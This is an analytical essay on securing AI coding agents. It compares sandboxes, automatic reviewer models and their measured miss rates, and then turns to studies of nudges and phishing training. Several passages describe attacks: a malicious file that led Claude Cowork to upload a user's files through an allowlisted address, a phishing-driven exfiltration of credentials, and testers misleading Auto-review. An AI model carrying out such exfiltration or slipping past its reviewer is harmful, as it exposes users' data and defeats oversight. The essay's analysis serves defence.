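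Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals constantly experimenting with substitutes, with no reliable technique that all of them adopted. People who write prompt injections will probably respond to new agent defaults the same way, so a default that works well against today's attacks may do worse against next year's. Honest mistakes don't pose this problem, because no one is designing them to get around the default.

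GitHub, which hosts software projects, made two-factor authentication a requirement instead of changing a default. In May 2022, about 16.5% of its active users had two-factor authentication, according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer*. According to GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2023), from 13 March 2023 GitHub notified selected contributors that they had 45 days to turn it on, after which they could postpone for up to a week before GitHub restricted their access.

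GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of contributors who were required to use two-factor authentication in 2023 complied. Comparing that figure with the earlier rate of 16.5% exaggerates the effect, because GitHub started with people whose accounts mattered most to other people's software, and they may have been more willing or already enrolled. Among all active contributors, use of two-factor authentication rose by 54%. If that is a relative increase from roughly 16.5%, the share reached only about 25%. GitHub also doesn't say whether fewer accounts were stolen.

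To make the two-factor authentication requirement more bearable, GitHub redesigned the set-up process and asked people to check their settings 28 days later. The check helped 25% of users fix a mistake or replace a lost login method. Support requests about two-factor authentication fell by a third, although far more people were using it.

Employers can impose similar requirements on agent users. OpenAI (2026) describes settings that its own staff cannot override, including one that keeps Codex in sandboxed modes. This prevents frustrated users from switching to full-access mode, which they could still do if sandboxing were only the default.

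### A boundary that makes prompts unnecessary

A compulsory sandbox is tolerable only if people can get most of their work done inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains how Claude Code's sandbox works. When the agent runs a command, the operating system applies two limits:

1. The command can change files only in the current project folder.
2. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a separate program that checks each destination against an approved list. A new destination produces a prompt.

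Both limits also apply to any program the command starts. An allow-rule for `python count_rows.py` permits whatever the script contains, but in the sandbox the same script can't delete folders elsewhere on the machine, even if the agent has rewritten it.

The file and network limits protect each other. An agent that could read private login keys and contact any website could send the keys away, and one that could change any file could tamper with the system to escape the network limit.

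Commands that stay within the sandbox's limits can run without prompts. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). Someone who used to see 100 prompts a day would see 16. If 1 in 1,000 of the original prompts was for a harmful action, and all the harmful actions went outside the limits, 1 in 160 of the remaining prompts would be for a harmful action. Users could still miss requests that rare, but they would have far more time for each prompt.

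The 84% figure refers to interruptions, not harm prevented. A sandbox doesn't prevent harm within its limits, so the agent can still ruin files in the project folder or misuse a permitted destination. InfoQ describes a malicious file that caused Claude Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the transfer because Anthropic's address was on the approved list. Anthropic then changed the proxy to accept only the credentials issued for that user's session.

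Users can also overestimate what a sandbox covers. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts commands, but Claude Code's file tools and connections to add-on services run outside it. Confining those too requires a container or virtual machine.

### A second model at the boundary

Some actions have to cross the sandbox's boundary, such as downloading a package or sending finished code to a server. The sandbox alone can only block them or prompt the user for approval. With automatic review, a second model approves or blocks them instead.

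OpenAI added this to Codex in April 2026 under the name Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside the company:

| What happened | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to automatic review | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way to continue | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

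All 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The sandbox prevented most of these interruptions, and the reviewer prevented nearly all the rest. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the proportions depend on the task and the sandbox's settings.

The reviewer is a separate agent that considers what the user asked for, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. Trębacz and colleagues keep it separate because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which gives it an incentive to treat a refusal as an obstacle. When the reviewer denies an action, it explains why, and Codex can look for an acceptable alternative. The software stops the session after repeated denials.

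The reviewer approved 99% of the requests it saw, while Anthropic cites a 97% approval rate among Claude Code users as a sign of careless clicking. The approval rate is as poor a measure of care for a model as it is for a person.

### What automatic reviewers miss

Both companies have tested their reviewers on actions known to be harmful. The table gives the share that the reviewer let through.

| Reviewer | Test set | Missed |
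| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 12% before changes, 7% after |
| Codex, April 2026 | Generated overreach | 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Generated prompt injections that steal data or run an attacker's code | 0.7% |
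| Codex, April 2026 | The same, plus destructive deletion and data tampering | 9.8% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a test of AI monitors | 3.9% |

The test sets differ too much to rank the two products. In MonitoringBench, for example, the reviewer gets credit if it denies any action in a sequence. OpenAI also says most of the additional misses in the broader injection test were actions that weren't serious enough to block.

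The 17% is probably the closest to what a user would experience, because those actions came from real sessions. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. We also can't use this set to tell whether people would have done better, because Anthropic drew it partly from actions that an employee had refused. The human catch rate on those actions is 100% because of how they were selected.

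The miss rate is partly a design choice. Claude Code's reviewer uses a quick first check to flag actions for a slower second one. The first check alone missed 6.6% of the overreach but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second check reduced the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid interrupting the work, much as users do when they set a high threshold for refusing a prompt.

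A separate test of prompt injection provides little evidence about the reviewer. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review on. But only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, so the models were already resisting nearly all the attacks without the reviewer. Repeated attempts at the same scenario also aren't independent, and no successes in 72 scenarios would be unsurprising even if about 4% of similar ones worked.

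The same test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, because the model it protected was easier to attack. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded in full-access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review mode. The difference includes the effect of the sandbox, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

### Claude Code's change of default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans. Anthropic also stopped charging those users for the reviewer's extra computation. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude through cloud providers still had to turn auto mode on. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week for individual and Team plans.

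All three reasons people keep a default apply to auto mode. Users don't have to do anything, Anthropic openly recommends it, and new users will never have known anything else. It also removes interruptions, so few people have a reason to switch it off. According to staff, almost everyone at Anthropic used auto mode, which was already the default for internal use.

The change is least likely to affect users who had chosen bypass mode, though they would gain the most from it. Prompts gave them no protection, so automatic review would be a large improvement, but a new default applies to people who have made no choice. Anthropic may show users with a different default a one-time invitation to switch, and it doesn't change settings that users or administrators have pinned. Neither announcement includes figures on how many people accepted the invitation or kept auto mode.

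Anthropic's main evidence from real use predates the change. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. The model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automatic review. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

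Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience, caution or type of work. People who chose automatic review may have given agents longer and riskier jobs, which would make that mode look worse than it is. They may also have known better how to set up a safe project, which would make it look better than it is.

Restricting the comparison to flagged sessions could also make equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, about six of which contained serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 100 manual sessions and 263 automatic-review sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Automatic review might get more flags if its sessions are longer. Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind of session was flagged.

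The staggered release allows a better comparison. Team users who had never picked a mode were switched to automatic review in August, while Enterprise users stayed on manual approval for longer. If serious harm per session fell among Team users but not Enterprise users, differences in who chooses automatic review couldn't explain the drop.

### Who should judge what the user wants

Wang and colleagues argued in April 2026 that people's judgement of their own intentions is indispensable to agent security. They gave five reasons:

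- Requests such as "fix this bug" are too vague to check an agent's actions against.
- Some of the missing information, such as how much risk the user will accept, isn't in the request at all, so a more capable model can't recover it.
- An attacker who can manipulate the agent's model may be able to manipulate the reviewing model too.
- A rule that the user sets directly, such as permission to read one folder, leaves nothing to infer.
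- Companies had all kept people involved, and none of the 21 products examined used automatic checks of intent.

Later deployments have made the last reason out of date. Claude Code's auto mode was already an exception in March, OpenAI released Auto-review in April, and by the end of October checks of this kind were becoming the default across most Claude apps. Wang and colleagues' claim that no product had adopted risk-based approval is also out of date, since auto mode and Auto-review both let routine actions through and stop dangerous ones.

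A weaker version of the claim holds, because these products still leave some decisions to people. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic wants people to review high-stakes changes.

Anthropic's test results support the argument about missing information. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic had not found a rewording of the reviewer's instructions that fixed this and whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A more capable model might interpret the available evidence better, but it still wouldn't have information the user never mentioned.

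This doesn't mean the user has to approve every action. An approval given without reading doesn't show what the user wants. In Yan's experiment, people with their own rules often approved actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take. Automatic review can refer doubtful cases to the user, as it did for 3 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot. But it is unlikely to refer an action if it wrongly classifies the user as having consented.

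OpenAI concedes that its testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and it does not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. Trębacz and colleagues say that no one should rely on Auto-review to catch a model that is deliberately hiding its aims. But Li and colleagues found, using rigged agents, that people are also easy to mislead.

The two companies argue that automatic review is better than a tired or distracted user, which is a more modest claim than the one Wang and colleagues reject. In Anthropic's planted-command test, its reviewer caught 89% of dangerous commands and people caught 13.6%, which is strong evidence for the companies' claim. The test doesn't show that the reviewer is better than someone who reads carefully, and Anthropic acknowledged in March that the switch would arguably be a step backwards for careful readers.

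The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but would rather not depend on either. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the reviewer, and wants independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

One of Anthropic's security exercises supports him. A phishing attack led an employee to ask Claude Code to collect cloud login credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts, according to InfoQ. Because the request came from the user, a reviewer checking for consent could easily have concluded that the user had consented. Limits on which files the agent can read and which addresses it can contact would have stopped the transfer, whoever requested it.

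Strict limits also block acceptable actions. In OpenAI's snapshot, 7.2% of actions needed to go outside the sandbox, and the reviewer classed nearly all of them as acceptable. With no reviewer and no prompts, the agent could not have taken them. Widening the sandbox to allow them would also have allowed harmful actions of the same kind.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the chance of a failure from the damage it could do. Automatic review mainly lowers the chance, and a sandbox mainly limits the damage. A sandbox with access to the shared server would not have helped the user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Anthropic says auto mode would block the deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible. Giving the agent an account that can't delete shared branches would prevent the deletion more reliably, but a user who did want those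 branches gone would have to delete them by hand.

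## Nudges, reminders and training

Users have to create a restricted account or switch on a sandbox themselves unless the software does so by default or their employer does it for them. A company can encourage them with nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any option or changing its price. It can also train them to recognise danger.

### Telling people what their apps had done

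In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015) followed 23 Android users for 22 days on their own phones. In the first week, they only recorded what the apps did. In the second week, they gave participants AppOps, a settings screen for turning off individual permissions for each app. For the last eight days, they also sent a daily full-screen message showing how many apps had read the participant's location, contacts, calendar or call log, and how often. The message had a highlighted button that opened AppOps.

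Participants withdrew many permissions using the settings screen alone, without the messages. In the second week, 22 of the 23 participants opened it, and 15 withdrew a total of 272 permissions. But the share who opened it each day fell from 39% on the tenth day of the study to below 10% a few days later. Once the messages started, 16 participants withdrew another 122 permissions, 95 of them within ten minutes of responding to a message. Five of these 16 had withdrawn nothing the week before.

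Every participant received the messages, so the only comparison is with the same people a week earlier. Some of the 122 changes might have happened anyway, though the falling interest in AppOps suggests that most would not have.

Each kind of message came twice, four days apart. Participants received both messages in 41 cases, and opened the settings after 23 of the first messages and 11 of the second. The drop looks like habituation, but participants may already have made the changes they wanted. The second message also counted accesses over only four days, while the first covered two weeks or more. Almuhimedi and colleagues found that people were more likely to open the settings when the count was higher, and all eight people they interviewed said the count was what caught their attention.

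An agent product could send a similar summary, but a count of accesses would probably be less useful, because a coding agent may need to read 4,000 files in a day to do its work. It might be better to report access that the agent has never used. If users learn that an agent has had permission to delete their email for a month and never needed it, they can withdraw that permission with little disruption.

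### Password meters and notices about two-factor login

People respond to a nudge more readily when it protects something they care about. In 2013, Egelman and colleagues tested password meters, the bars that rate a new password as weak or strong. *The Impact of Password Meters on Password Selection*, a summary from LERSSE, a security laboratory at the University of British Columbia, reports that people who saw a meter when they had to change their real passwords chose significantly stronger ones. In a follow-up experiment with an unimportant account, the meters made no observable difference, because people reused weak passwords from similar accounts.

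Egelman thought this was reasonable. He told Network Computing, in *How Password Strength Meters Can Improve Security*, that people have limited memory and shouldn't waste it on accounts of little value.

Renaud et al. (2017) also found no effect when they showed students various visual nudges on the registration page of a university application for checking course dates and grades. They ran two randomised studies, with 497 and 776 participants. A later field study did get people to create stronger passwords, but it combined a nudge with information about password strength and rewarded people by letting them keep stronger passwords for longer.

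If agent users behave similarly, a reminder to use a sandbox will have more effect in a project that holds customer data than in a weekend experiment. Users already get too much security advice, and they would also get less of it if the software sent the reminder only where it detected something valuable.

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, Golla, Ho and colleagues (2021) showed notices about two-factor authentication to American Facebook users who had not turned it on. About 697,000 people each saw one of nine wordings. Three more experiments, with around 600,000 people each, tested changes to the design. The comparison group always saw another version of the notice, so the results show which version works best but not how much better it is than no notice.

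| Change to the notice | Effect on clicks to turn on two-factor login |
| --- | --- |
| Headline says users can increase their own protection | 33% more |
| Text explains when Facebook would ask for a code | 28% more |
| Headline includes the user's first name | 26% more |
| Notice blocks the news feed | 22% more |
| A grey "Not now" button sits beside the blue "Turn on" | 11% more |
| Headline says security is Facebook's responsibility | No significant change |
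| Text says that set-up takes just a few minutes | No significant change |

These are relative increases from a very low starting point. The statistical model implies that about 1% of people clicked the plainest notice. Combining the best headline with the best explanation would raise that to only about 1.7%, or seven more people in every 1,000. The increase is still worthwhile because Facebook has so many users.

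Of the users who turned on two-factor login, 95.2% still had it enabled after 90 days, so they stayed protected without having to think about the notice again.

Telling people what two-factor login would do increased clicks, but telling them it was quick did not. In a notice about an agent's sandbox, telling users that the sandbox blocks changes outside the project folder might therefore work better than promising a two-minute set-up.

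### Why the published averages are too high

In a 2022 meta-analysis, Mertens and colleagues estimated the average effect of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations. This may overstate the true effect, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

Suppose a nudge does nothing, and 200 teams each test it on 100 people. By chance, about five of them will find a statistically significant benefit. If only those five publish, the average published benefit will be about 0.47 standard deviations. This exaggeration is largest in small studies, because they can detect a small effect only when they overestimate it.

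Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that combines several corrections for that bias.

| Kind of nudge | Average before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Structure of the choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
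| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |

In the reanalysis by Maier and colleagues, the data for all nudges combined fit a zero average effect about as well as a positive one, so the paper doesn't show that nudges as a whole have no effect, despite its title. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect was 0.11. The evidence against an average effect was strong for nudges that provide information and moderate for those that offer assistance. The estimate for nudges that change the structure of the choice is very uncertain, ranging from 0 to 0.43.

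Szaszi and colleagues used a different correction and got an average of −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). But Replication Index also objects to relying on any single average, because the true effects vary so much that an average is a poor guide to a specific nudge. For example, a message about location tracking has little in common with a smaller plate in a canteen.

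Government trials avoid much of the publication problem. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete records of two American teams that test nudges for public agencies, covering 126 randomised trials and 23 million people. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that these nudges increased take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed the gap mainly to selective publication and small samples in the academic trials.

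Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, that averages like the journal figure combine results that aren't comparable and include studies that don't properly test the question.

For an agent company planning to send reminders, 1.4 points is probably the better starting guess. The government trials mostly tested reminders, simpler wording and personalised messages at scale, which is close to what the company would do. The phone study had only 23 participants, and publication bias favours small studies with striking results. The Facebook experiments were large enough to measure small differences precisely, but a company can still choose which of its experiments to publish.

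### Phishing training in two large organisations

Training people to spot phishing is harder, because they have to use what they learn each time a suspicious email arrives. Many employers use embedded training, in which they send staff fake phishing emails and show anyone who clicks the link a page explaining what they missed.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain and colleagues, 2021) tested phishing training for 15 months with more than 14,000 employees of one company. The training did not make them more resistant to phishing, and it may have made some more susceptible. One possible reason is that employees who saw a page from the security team felt that someone else was protecting them. Warnings on suspicious emails did help, perhaps because employees saw them when they had to decide what to do.

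For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten fake phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. They randomly assigned employees to receive either no training or one of several kinds of training after a failure. Trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, according to Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short*.

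SC Media UK's *Research* reports that 56% of employees clicked at least one link over the eight months, and more than a quarter failed at least twice. If every employee were equally likely to fail each time, a failure rate of only about 8% per email would produce that 56%. At that rate, about 1,500 people would fail in a single campaign sent to the whole staff. Training that prevented another 330 failures would do little to stop an attacker who needs one stolen password.

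Most employees hardly looked at the training, and fewer than a quarter formally completed it. Those who finished an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to fail later. But the exercise may not have caused the difference, because conscientious people are probably more likely both to finish an exercise and to check their email carefully.

Ho and colleagues also found that, for some kinds of training, people who completed more sessions were more likely to fail afterwards. This result has the same problem, because employees received another session only after another failure, so those with the most training were the ones who kept failing.

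The hospital also required everyone to take a cybersecurity course each year. In *Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn't work* (KPBS, 2025), Mirian said that employees who had just taken it were as likely to click as those who had taken it 8 to 12 months earlier. The simplest explanation is that the course did not help. A benefit that lasted the whole year would produce the same result, but that would be surprising for a course people stop thinking about once they finish it.

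### The case for training

The hospital trial can't show what would happen without any training, because even the control group had to take the annual course. Defenders of training could also argue that the lessons didn't get a fair test, because most people closed them without finishing. Some earlier studies found remarkable improvement, while others found none. Christian Dameff, who worked on the hospital trial, told SC Media that many of those studies were controlled tests on students. They suggest that people can learn to spot phishing when they pay attention to the lesson, but it is much easier to get people's attention in a laboratory than in a hospital.

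Employers may have reason to train staff even if training barely works, because cybersecurity insurance often requires it. This requirement helps explain why training is so common, but it is weak evidence that training prevents attacks.

A stronger argument is that training should be judged by how many people report suspicious emails rather than how many click on them. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting such emails. The company used the reports to detect phishing campaigns quickly and with little extra work, and employees kept reporting throughout the study. If a few people report an email early, the security team can remove it before thousands of others open it. The study doesn't show that training produced those reports, but teaching people to report something odd is a more realistic goal than teaching them never to be fooled.

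Agent users could help each other in the same way. If a careful user reports that an agent tried to delete shared branches, the company can use that report to improve its automatic reviewer, which could protect people who would never have noticed the problem. But the report usually comes too late to help the person who makes it, unless they also stopped the action.

### Settings users change once and dangers they must keep noticing

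Most safety guidance for agents involves both one-time effort, as with turning on two-factor login, and repeated effort, as with applying phishing training to every email.

| Guidance | What one decision can settle | What the user still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use a sandbox | Limits on every later command | Handle tasks that need something outside it |
| Keep secrets away | Which existing passwords and keys the agent can read | Store new ones out of its reach |
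| Grant least access | What the agent can reach at the start | Narrow the access again after widening it |
| Read each request | Which actions produce a prompt | Judge every prompt that appears |
| Watch the agent | Nothing | Pay attention for as long as it runs |

Reminders seem best suited to the first three rows, particularly to access that a user widened for one task and forgot about. Apple introduced a similar reminder in iOS 8. If a user lets an app read their location in the background, the phone occasionally asks whether they want to continue. An agent could ask at the end of a task whether to close the network connection that the user opened for it. By then the user would no longer need the access, so they would lose almost nothing by agreeing.

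Reminding people to read every prompt is less promising. The reminder would become another repeated message, and even a user who took it seriously would have to stay alert through hundreds of harmless requests. Someone who catches 90% of harmful actions has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten.

Reminders about settings would not do much on their own either. Suppose a reminder persuades an extra 1.4% of people who run agents in bypass mode to switch to automatic review. Their catch rate might rise from zero to 89%, the reviewer's result in Anthropic's planted-command test, but the average across everyone who started in bypass mode would rise by only about 1.2 percentage points. Training that reduced missed actions by 1.7 points, as much as it reduced failures in the hospital, would do slightly more on average.

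The reminder takes much less effort, though, since it lasts a few seconds and nobody has to remember it afterwards. A new default could achieve far more with as little effort from users. If it had the average effect that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for yes-or-no choices, about 27 percentage points, it would move 270,000 people instead of 14,000. That estimate is generous, because a new default normally doesn't change the setting for people who have already chosen bypass mode.

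These comparisons use effects measured in hospital email and public services, so they show only the likely scale of a change among agent users. They also assume that training teaches vigilance, but it can also teach facts that help people choose their settings. A user who learns that an allow-rule for Python lets the agent run any code, or that a line in a project file doesn't block anything, can apply that knowledge once when setting up a project instead of recalling it at every prompt. An employer could also have staff set up a sandbox and remove their broadest allow-rules during the training session, so that the new settings protect them even if they forget the rest of the lesson.
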